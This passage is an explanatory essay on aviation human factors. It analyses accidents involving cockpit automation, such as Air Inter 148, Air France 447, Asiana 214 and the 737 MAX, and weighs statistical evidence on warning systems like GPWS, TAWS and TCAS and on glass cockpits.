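A better display mainly raises *n*, while CRM mainly raises *s* and *r*. On Flight 173 the fuel gauges showed pounds, and the crew had to work out how long the fuel would last. At 12,000 pounds an hour, 3,000 pounds lasts 15 minutes. If the display had shown the minutes remaining, the crew would not have had to do this calculation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better display raises *n* from 0.6 to 0.9, and that training raises both *s* and *r* from 0.5 to 0.8. The crew then corrects this share of the captain's errors:

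| | Old display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained crew | 15% | 23% |
| Trained crew | 38% | 58% |

The better display adds about 8 percentage points with an untrained crew and 19 with a trained one. In this situation, the display helps the copilot notice a problem and the training helps them speak up about it, and neither helps much without the other.

An interface can also replace training by preventing the error. If captains make 1,000 such errors with the old display, training the crew leads to about 230 more corrections. If a redesign prevents 900 of those errors, training adds only about 23. For example, shape-coded knobs let a pilot feel which lever he is holding, so he has less need of a copilot trained to watch his hand. The knobs also work on every flight, whereas the Navy repeats its course every year.

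An airline can start a training course within months without changing its aircraft, while old instruments can stay in service for decades. Training can also help with problems that no designer foresaw. Unlike a low-fuel warning, the habit of asking what a fault might distract the crew from would help with many kinds of fault.

Neither remedy works well if both pilots get their information from the same faulty source. In the experiments on automation bias, two-person crews followed wrong advice even after training in how to verify it. Even an assertive copilot will agree with the captain if both read the same false message. To disagree, he needs something else to check, such as a separate engine gauge, and enough understanding of the automation to see that the two conflict. O'Connor and colleagues noted that the Navy had last systematically updated its curriculum in 1999, and warned that it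 would have to change for the next generation of highly automated aircraft.

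## What accident investigations show about cockpit automation

Even experienced pilots showed mode confusion in simulators, but only real accidents can show whether such mistakes kill people. Investigators can sometimes determine this because flight recorders let them reconstruct what the automation did and what the crew said, often to the second.

### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. The captain had planned to approach from the other direction but changed his plan late to avoid a delay. The published approach called for a 3.3° descent, or about 800 feet per minute at normal approach speed. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain in less than a minute. Of the 96 people aboard, 87 died.

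The A320's autopilot could follow either a descent angle in degrees or a descent rate in feet per minute. Pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same window, and a separate button switched between the two modes. An angle of 3.3° appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The digits were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode.

The two quantities are related by:

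descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

At a ground speed of 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet per minute, a descent angle of 3.3° gives a descent rate of about 820 feet per minute. Entering the same two digits in the wrong mode therefore made the aircraft descend about four times as fast as it should have.

The *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993) concludes that the captain quite probably confused the modes or dialled in the wrong number. He may have forgotten to change the mode, or pressed an identical button next to the knob. The commission of investigation could not rule out a fault in the panel but thought it very improbable.

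The crew had several ways to notice the mistake. The vertical speed needle went to the end of its scale and turned amber, the altimeter unwound quickly, and the nose was unusually low. The captain noticed the aircraft speeding up and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why. But the flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot, showed no error, because the autopilot was correctly following the settings on the panel. Both pilots were concentrating on their sideways position, since the controller's headings had left them off course. They also spoke little and skipped the required height checks. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the copilot 61, and neither had previously flown an aircraft with screens instead of dials.

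The commission was less certain that the display caused this crash than people who cite it often are. It wrote that it was "totally unable" to demonstrate a direct causal link between the cockpit layout and the accident, although it thought the design made this kind of error more likely, especially when workload rose suddenly. Its best evidence that the design invited errors came from other flights. Crews in different countries had confused the two modes on at least two earlier occasions, and a ground proximity warning had alerted them in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities knew about these incidents. One airline had forbidden its pilots to use the angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training.

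Air Inter had not fitted ground proximity warnings to its A320s. The commission calculated that the first useful alarm would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. A typical crew takes up to six seconds to react, and the autopilot needs about seven more, so there would have been time to stop the descent. But the commission would not say that the alarm would have saved the aircraft. The equipment then available would also have sounded a false alarm for two minutes earlier in the approach, and a crew used to false alarms might have ignored the real one. If the airline had trained its crews to react every time and changed its approaches to avoid the false alarms, the commission thought the crew would very probably have pulled up.

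According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the display was corrected so that the window now shows all the digits of a descent rate, as in "-3300".

### Air France 447

In the Air Inter crash, the autopilot carried out a mistaken instruction, whereas on Air France Flight 447 it disconnected during the flight. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Because the measured speeds no longer agreed, the computers disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust, and turned off the flight envelope protection that normally prevents a stall.

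A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, the angle of attack, is too steep and it loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot who was flying raised it. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, although the left-hand speed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), published by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, attributes the accident to the loss of reliable speed readings, followed by the wrong control inputs and the crew's failure to recognize the stall.

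According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings, which they needed to trigger the warning, as invalid. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. Pulling the nose up was the wrong action, but it turned the warning off. The copilot did this at least twice in response to the renewed warning.

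This is a serious design flaw, but it does not explain why the aircraft stalled. The warning had already sounded for most of a minute, as designed, and the crew had not reacted. By the time it stopped, the captain was returning to the cockpit, and in the BEA's view it was doubtless too late to recover.

Earlier in the sequence, the crew received no message that the speeds disagreed. They saw a series of messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, which one copilot read out in no clear order. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack. The flight director bars disappeared and returned, and may have guided the pilots to do the opposite of what the stall required. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that the crew either took the warnings for false alarms or mistook the shaking of a stall for a sign of flying too fast.

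To test whether the Flight 447 crew were simply poor pilots, BEA examined other flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews had also tended to treat a stall warning as false, so BEA concluded that other pilots would probably react to the first warning in the same way. But the earlier crews had stayed close to their flight paths, which were safe, whereas Flight 447 climbed. The evidence from other crews explains that climb less well than it explains the reaction to the warning.

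More reliable airspeed probes would also have prevented the crash. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes could ice up and had just begun to replace them. European regulators had decided not to require the replacement, partly because pilots had a procedure for flying without reliable airspeed readings. The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had all relied on this procedure, and so had overlooked how often crews did not follow it.

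### Asiana 214

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) covers Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit a seawall while approaching San Francisco on the morning of 6 July 2013. The pilots could see the runway, and nothing on the aircraft had failed. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that three of the 291 passengers died.

The 777 has an autothrottle, which adjusts the engines to keep the aircraft at a chosen speed. The pilot flying was new to the 777 and was too high on the approach. He selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because the altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft's current altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle in HOLD mode, which leaves the levers where the pilot put them. The autothrottle was no longer controlling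 the speed, although the pilot thought it was.

According to Roger Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, Boeing added HOLD mode so that pilots could adjust the thrust briefly without first disconnecting the autothrottle, as they had to on older aircraft. The name probably didn't help, since a pilot could easily take "hold" to mean that the system is holding the speed.

The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning one back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode. NTSB investigators found that the two were never off together on this approach, and that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the effect.

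At about 500 feet the aircraft sank through the normal approach path at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines idling. The mode display showed HOLD, and the airspeed was displayed in front of both pilots, but no one called out "speed" until the aircraft was at 90 feet and 110 knots. The monitoring pilot then applied full thrust, too late to clear the seawall in front of the runway.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it among the contributing factors. Asiana admitted that its pilots should have watched their speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. KQED reports that American and European regulators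 had already warned Boeing about the problem.

A pilot on a visual approach should check the airspeed every few seconds, whatever the autothrottle is doing. But an autothrottle that almost always controls the speed is likely to cause automation complacency. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reports that he also said automation had made aviation safer. WGBH's *NTSB* (2014) quotes him as saying that designers trying to compensate for human error had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types".

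### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail that keeps the aircraft balanced. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

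The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly read high, MCAS could move the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5°, roughly half of its possible travel in that direction, in about ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS would start again if the reading was still high.

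On the Lion Air flight, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° too high. The captain corrected the nose-down movements more than 20 times before handing control to the copilot, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived. The captain's control column had been shaking since take-off to warn of a stall, and the crew saw messages that the speeds and altitudes on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Nothing showed that MCAS was active, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual. Boeing had intended every MAX to have an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

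The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, which stopped MCAS, and continued to Jakarta. An extra pilot was in the cockpit and may have had more time to think. The crew's written report did not mention the shaking control column or that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew did not know how serious the problem was.

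The Ethiopian crew had received instructions issued after the first crash, and they also switched off the motor. By then the aircraft was badly out of balance. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the pilots from moving the stabilizer with the hand wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the repeated MCAS commands. The American and French investigators agreed, but objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew managed thrust and the stabilizer.

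### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The certification rules help explain why Boeing let one sensor control such a powerful system. They grade each possible failure by its consequences. A "major" failure, which makes the flight harder but not disastrous, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and the FAA's guidance does not allow a single fault to cause it.

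Boeing graded an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would notice within seconds and correct it. Let *q* be the share of crews who fail to do so. If the fault occurs at the highest permitted rate, the rate of crashes per flight hour is:

10⁻⁵ × *q*

To keep this below 10⁻⁹, *q* must be no more than 10⁻⁴, so at most one crew in 10,000 can fail. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault on airline flights, two crashed. Three crews are far too few to estimate the true failure rate, but a rate anywhere near one in 10,000 is very hard to believe.

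Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but a 2019 NTSB report on the two accidents found that Boeing had moved the stabilizer without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. Its test pilots therefore did not also have to deal with the shaking column and misleading messages. US House investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had considered the result catastrophic.

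The MAX was a failure of both machine and interface. If MCAS had compared the aircraft's two sensors, it would not have acted on the false readings, and neither aircraft would have crashed in this way, however confusing the alerts were. But Indonesia's investigators pointed out that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor passed certification because of what Boeing had assumed about pilots. Better human factors engineering would have exposed that assumption and led to a better machine.

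Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Boeing also activated the missing alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree, and the FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again.

### The law on alerts and certification

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and directed the FAA to use more realistic assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. It also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after 27 December 2022 unless the crew alerting system separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. Boeing had put such a system in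 the 757 and 767 in the early 1980s, but the 737 still did not have one.

Two new versions of the 737, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached. Boeing argued that pilots who flew several versions would be safer if the cockpits matched. Some families of the victims wanted Congress to keep the deadline. In December 2022 Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the Act became law.

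In exchange, Boeing has to give the MAX 10 an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Within three years of the MAX 10's certification, airlines must add both to the MAX aircraft they already fly. Boeing said in 2025 that it expected certification in 2026. Congress wrote the full alerting requirement because of the MAX, but it applies only to future designs.

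### The FAA's reviews of many cases

The FAA has twice studied whether such accidents have something in common. It began its first review after a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people. The copilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, and the crew then struggled against the autopilot. The review team published *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* in June 1996.

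The team reviewed accidents, incident reports and research, and interviewed airlines, manufacturers and pilots. It found that crews had trouble understanding what the automation was doing and why, and lost track of the active mode, the flight path or the aircraft's speed and height. It found these weaknesses to some degree in the aircraft of every manufacturer it studied, including types that had not crashed. The team made 51 recommendations covering design, training and certification. It also criticized regulators for lacking good methods to evaluate how people would use a new cockpit.

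A joint working group of the FAA and industry published the second review, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, in 2013. It analysed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary incident reports, along with observers' records from 9,155 ordinary flights. Many of the problems from 1996 remained. Pilots still confused modes and made errors programming the flight management system, and some relied on automation so much that they were reluctant to take over. The group also found weaknesses in manual flying.

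The 2013 review also found that pilots regularly prevent accidents by dealing with equipment faults, changed clearances and other surprises, and that the aviation system depends on this. The evidence came largely from the observers' records of ordinary flights, and crash reports contain little of it.

The pooled cases show that the four accidents were not isolated events, but they don't measure how much risk automation adds. The 2013 group chose accidents that involved managing the flight path, so a high rate of automation problems among them may only reflect that choice.

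### Hindsight and the missing flights

A good investigation provides the best evidence of how a design and a crew's actions can together cause a crash. A laboratory experiment probably would not have revealed that lowering the nose could restart a stall warning. Investigators can also use one crash to find a fault that affects a whole fleet. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change MCAS.

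Investigators know how the flight ended and look for what caused it. In the Air Inter cockpit, the pilots had to divide their attention among many indications, including an amber needle that seems like the only one that matters to someone who knows about the mountain. The French commission acknowledged that its understanding might differ substantially from what anyone could have known at the time.

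The record of what a crew saw also has gaps. The Air France recorder stored the speeds shown on the left-hand display and the standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, which was in front of the copilot who was flying. The Air Inter recorder did not store what the pilots had set on the autopilot panel, so the commission could not be sure how the wrong descent began. Recorders capture speech and control movements much better than attention, so statements about what a pilot noticed or believed are usually inferences.

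It is also difficult to say how much of a crash to blame on the interface. Several different changes might have prevented each of these accidents:

| Accident | Change to the machine or its automatic functions | Change to the interface | Action by the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Inter 148 | Automatic limit on descent rate near the ground | Separate displays for angle and rate | Check height against distance |
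| Air France 447 | Probes that resist ice | A message that the speeds disagree | Hold the nose and thrust steady |
| Asiana 214 | Autothrottle that adds thrust at low speed | A clear alert that speed control is off | Watch the airspeed |
| 737 MAX | MCAS that compares both sensors | A working alert for disagreeing sensors | Rebalance the aircraft, then switch off the motor |

All four accidents could be used to argue for or against better machines, or to argue for better interfaces. Investigators list causes and contributing factors but don't give each a percentage, and there is no obvious way to do so when removing any one of them might have prevented the accident.

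A bigger gap is that there is usually no investigation when envelope protection stops a pilot from stalling, an autopilot keeps a tired crew on course, or a pilot spots a wrong mode and corrects it. Suppose, hypothetically, that crews select a wrong mode on one flight in 1,000. With 33 million departures a year, that would be 33,000 errors. If one of them led to a fatal crash, crews or other safeguards would have dealt with the other 32,999.

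A manufacturer could redesign the display based on the same 33,000 errors, even if no one had died. Two earlier incidents like Air Inter's could have prompted Airbus to do this, but the reports never reached the company.

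## Before-and-after evidence from warning systems and glass cockpits

Investigators seldom hear about flights in which a warning prevented a crash, but they can count whether fewer aircraft crash once airlines have installed the warning system. Regulators have several times required a whole fleet to install one new device by a fixed date. Researchers can treat such a requirement as a natural experiment, analysing it much like a planned one. This is the closest aviation comes to testing one interface change at a time in real flying. Other changes in the same years complicate the comparison, and because many airlines install the device well before the deadline, there is often no sharp break in the accident record to look for.

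### Warnings that look down

The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) measures the aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground directly below. It warns the crew if the aircraft descends too fast near the ground, flies over ground that is rising quickly, sinks after take-off, flies low without its wheels and flaps set for landing, or drops below the radio beam that leads to the runway. US airlines have had to carry GPWS since 1974, according to *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, a report by an FAA official (Potter, 2006).

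Because GPWS looks straight down, it cannot detect a mountain until the aircraft is over the lower slopes. Suppose an aircraft flies level at speed *v*, at height *h* above flat ground, towards a slope with gradient *s*. The time between crossing the foot of the slope and hitting it is:

*h* / (*v* × *s*)

An aircraft flying level at 250 knots (about 422 feet per second), 2,000 feet above ground that rises 30 feet for every 100, has about 16 seconds before impact. Less time than that remains when the warning sounds, because the system needs a moment to measure how fast the ground is rising. The time shrinks as the slope steepens, and there is none if the terrain is a cliff.

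GPWS also might not warn a crew descending steadily, with wheels and flaps down, towards a field short of the runway. Every normal landing involves a similar descent, so the designers had to suppress some warnings in that configuration. Elsewhere the system gave false warnings, for example when an aircraft safely crossed a ridge on an approved approach, which gave crews reason to doubt the real ones.

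American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The crew had selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight management system, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) worked, but sounded only about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots applied full power and pulled up, but did not retract the airbrakes they had extended for the descent.

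According to a widely repeated count, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal CFIT accidents a year before GPWS and two a year by the mid-1970s, a fall of some 40%. Over five years on each side, those rates would mean about 17 accidents before and 10 after, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fall is believable mainly because GPWS targets this kind of accident.

### Warnings that look ahead

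The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) keeps the GPWS functions and adds a stored map, which lets it warn of mountains ahead of the aircraft. Crews typically get a caution about a minute before a predicted collision and a command to pull up about half a minute before. They also see high ground in colour on a display.

After the Cali crash, the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center found that a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) could have prevented 95–100% of the past accidents it analysed, assuming the pilots pulled up when warned. In March 2000 the FAA required TAWS in turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats, and in all turbine-powered airliners. Aircraft built after March 2002 had to be built with it, and older ones had to have it by 29 March 2005. The rule also required flight manuals to describe how crews should react to a warning, so it introduced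 an interface and a procedure together.

In May 2006, Potter reported to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of US government and industry, that no US-registered aircraft equipped with TAWS had been in a CFIT accident. The FAA's investigators unofficially knew of no such accident anywhere in the world. CFIT had been the leading cause of deaths in commercial aviation when the team first met, but loss of control had since replaced it.

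Potter puts the "safety benefit" at 95% or more, but this figure is the share of airline passengers and crew who fly with TAWS, not the reduction in risk. The perfect record was also short. If US aircraft would otherwise have averaged one CFIT accident every two years, there was about a 56% chance of having none in the 14 months between the deadline and the report. Over six years, that chance would be 5%. The evidence was stronger than this calculation implies, because many aircraft had carried TAWS since the late 1990s and the record included small commercial and private aircraft as well as airliners.

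NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, credits TAWS with a 98% fall in airline CFIT over two decades. Satellite navigation, better approach procedures and better training must have contributed to that. Comparing CFIT with accidents that TAWS does not address is one way to allow for general improvements in safety. If those other accidents fell by 60% (an invented figure), 40% of them would remain, compared with 2% of CFIT accidents, and the fall specific to CFIT would still be 1 − 0.02/0.40, or 95%. This does not isolate the effect of TAWS, because some of the other improvements, especially satellite navigation, also help mainly with CFIT. But a general improvement in safety could hardly explain most of the fall.

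The decline in controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents bears more directly on the claim about interfaces than any laboratory evidence. The aircraft is working properly in a CFIT accident, so more reliable engines and structures cannot explain why these accidents became rare.

TAWS doesn't always prevent a crash. In May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people aboard. TAWS began warning the crew 38 seconds before impact, more than three times the warning the Cali crew had. The captain assumed the terrain database was wrong and switched the warnings off. A simulation showed that he could still have avoided the mountain 24 seconds after the first warning.

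In August 2013 a US-registered UPS freighter with TAWS hit a hillside short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, and both pilots died. Investigators found that newer software would have given the terrain alert 6.5 seconds earlier, but could not say whether the earlier alert would have saved the pilots. In May 2022 an Airbus A320 approached Paris in cloud after a controller gave its crew the wrong air pressure for their altimeters. The aircraft flew about 280 feet lower than its instruments showed. It came within six feet of the ground about a mile from the runway before the crew abandoned the approach, and TAWS gave no warning.

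Business aircraft have benefited less than airliners, although many carry the same equipment. NBAA counts 38 jets and turboprops in CFIT accidents from 2017 to 2025, with 114 deaths. Richard Meikle, who leads its working group on the subject, said pilots' response rates to the alerts were "generally quite poor", by day or night and over flat or mountainous ground. Some pilots seem to think they have more time than they do, and others don't believe the warning. Pilots have reported alerts on a normal visual approach to an airport near Las Vegas, and experiences like that teach people to wait before responding.

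### TCAS and the collision at Überlingen

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It works out the distance to each aircraft from the delay in the reply, then uses the distance and closing speed to estimate how soon the two aircraft will meet. A traffic advisory tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the two continue to converge, a resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or otherwise change their vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

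Airliner collisions were already too rare for a useful count of those before and after the US mandate, which took effect in the early 1990s. Researchers have instead simulated large numbers of near misses with and without the system. They express the result as a risk ratio, the chance of collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it. The ratio has to include collisions that TCAS causes, for example by telling a crew to climb into an aircraft they would have missed. In simplified form:

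risk ratio = 1 − *ce* + *i*

Here *c* is the share of crews who follow the advisory, *e* is the share of collisions it prevents when they do, and *i* is the number of new collisions the system causes for each one that would have happened without it. With invented values of *e* = 0.95 and *i* = 0.02, the ratio is 0.26 if 80% of crews comply and about 0.12 if 95% do. Better compliance would therefore more than halve the remaining risk without any change to the equipment. Modellers have estimated a roughly three- to fivefold reduction in collision risk for European airspace, but these estimates depend heavily on their assumptions about pilots.

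On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich responsible for both aircraft was working alone at two screens. Maintenance had shut down his main telephone system and part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision avoidance systems (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

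The 757's crew followed their TCAS command. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The controller could not see the TCAS commands in either aircraft, so he did not know that he was sending one into the other. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

German investigators blamed the controller's late response and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS advisory, but also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The crew had no clear rule for choosing between them when they conflicted. Going against a TCAS advisory is especially dangerous because the system coordinates the two aircraft,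 directing one to climb and the other to descend.

The Überlingen collision also followed an earlier warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. International rules did not state clearly until after Überlingen that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise. Engineers later changed the TCAS software so that it would more reliably reverse its advice when one aircraft was not complying. The clearer rule was arguably more important than the software change, and it required no new display.

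### The 2025 collision near Washington

TCAS's designers also chose to withhold resolution advisories close to the ground, because aircraft near airports routinely fly close together and a command to descend could be fatal.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was circling to land at Reagan National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, about 278 feet above sea level. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) worked as designed. It gave the pilots a traffic advisory, but the jet was too low for it to issue a command to climb or descend. The pilots did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

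The helicopter had no built-in collision warning, but its crew carried tablets with an application that could have detected the jet and given a visual and audible alert 48 seconds before the collision. The alert was unlikely to reach the pilots, because Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low along the river, their helmets could not receive the sound, and they would not have heard it over the noise of the aircraft.

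The altimeters were a less obvious problem. Regulations allow a barometric altimeter a small error, and the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how such errors affected their height. The crew flew above the route's published maximum altitude. Most of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed also wrongly believed that staying at or below that altitude would keep them clear of the airliners, a belief that even a perfect altimeter reading would not have corrected.

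Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. A helicopter pilot pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "pass behind". The crew said they had the traffic in sight, but the NTSB concluded that they had not positively identified the right aircraft among the lights.

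The NTSB tested a newer system, ACAS Xa, in simulations of the accident. In its current form, it would have warned the jet's crew about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. If engineers also changed it to give commands at lower altitudes, the risk of collision would fall by more than 90%. The simulations covered only this encounter and did not measure how many unwanted commands crews would get on ordinary landings. The NTSB listed the limits of the alerting systems only as a contributing factor. Its probable causes included the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and the agency's failure to act on repeated signs of danger. Moving the route would have protected both crews even without an alert.

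### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

Small private aircraft offered a larger natural experiment. Within a few years in the early 2000s, manufacturers switched almost all new light aircraft from round dials to glass cockpits with a moving map. Many models barely changed otherwise, and light aircraft crash often enough to compare accident rates between the two designs.

The NTSB's study compared 8,364 single-engine aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, of which 5,516 had glass cockpits and 2,848 had dials. The Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* summarizes the results. The aircraft had 266 accidents from 2002 to 2008, 62 of them fatal. Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots, gives the split as 125 accidents with glass and 141 with dials. For 2006 and 2007 the NTSB could also estimate rates per flight hour, which Plane & Pilot reports:

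| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | Dials | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.43 | 1.03 |

The aircraft with glass cockpits had fewer than half as many accidents per aircraft, about 2.3 per 100 against 5.0 for those with dials. The two groups had almost equal accident rates per flight hour, which suggests that the aircraft with dials had more accidents mostly because they flew more. The fatal accident rate per hour was 2.4 times as high with glass cockpits, but this figure is based on small numbers, and the flight hours come from an FAA survey that the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has criticized for persistent flaws in its methods.

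The groups also flew differently. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA about the study, explains that flying schools used more of the aircraft that had dials. Student pilots have many accidents during take-off and landing, but usually at low speeds, so people tend to survive. Owners of glass-cockpit aircraft made longer trips and spent more time flying on instruments, when accidents are more likely to be fatal. Pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft were on average more experienced and better qualified, but still had the higher fatal accident rate.

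Manufacturers objected that this was not a like-for-like comparison. Kenny (2020), in *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, a report for a US pilots' organization, made the objection more precise. When glass cockpits arrived, so did fast new designs from Cirrus and Columbia, and the NTSB had not accounted for the change in the fleet. Kenny sorted US accidents from 2001 to 2010 by type of aircraft. The rates below, worked out from his counts, are fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years (one aircraft in service for one year):

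| Type of aircraft | Dials | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28 trainers | 0.90 (31 accidents) | 0.59 (4) |
| Older designs of 200 horsepower or more | 1.19 (60) | 0.75 (12) |
| Cirrus and Columbia | 1.93 (6) | 1.80 (43) |
| All three together | 1.10 (97) | 1.27 (59) |

Glass cockpits have the lower rate in every row except the total. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern found in each of them. Cirrus and Columbia aircraft had the highest fatal rate with either kind of instrument, and they made up 51% of the glass fleet's time in service but less than 4% of the dial fleet's. If the glass fleet had had the same mix of types as the dial fleet, its overall rate would have been about 0.72 instead of 1.27.

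That doesn't prove that glass cockpits save lives. Chance would produce a gap of this size between the matched groups more than one time in ten. Kenny also had to count years instead of flight hours, so if glass-cockpit aircraft flew fewer hours a year, as the NTSB found, his figures make them look safer than they were. Rates for all accidents barely differed within the first two groups. But his comparison removes most of the evidence that glass cockpits made flying deadlier.

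Kenny's most consistent finding was that accidents during take-off, landing and abandoned landings were more common in aircraft with glass cockpits in all three groups, by about 12% in the trainers and 23% in the older high-powered designs. Among Cessna's larger models, the 182 and 206, the increase was more than 60%. Pilots new to the screens may have needed practice, or the moving tapes of numbers that show speed and height may be harder to read at a glance than a needle. Kenny suggested a controlled experiment to find out, similar to Grether's with altimeters.

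In the same large Cessnas, fatal accidents fell from 20 in about 20,300 aircraft-years with dials to four in 10,000 with glass cockpits. Nearly all of the glass-cockpit pilots' advantage, if it was real, came from fewer deaths. Their landing accidents increased, so an overall accident rate can obscure opposite effects of the same display.

Glass cockpit displays can also fail in new ways. In New Mexico in 2007, a blocked air intake disabled a pilot's airspeed, altitude and rate-of-climb readings at once. In an older aircraft, it would have disabled only the airspeed dial. The display showed that the air data computer had failed, but not why, or whether he could fix it in flight. The FAA's written tests for pilots had no questions about such displays, and most pilots had to find their own training.

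### Capstone in Alaska

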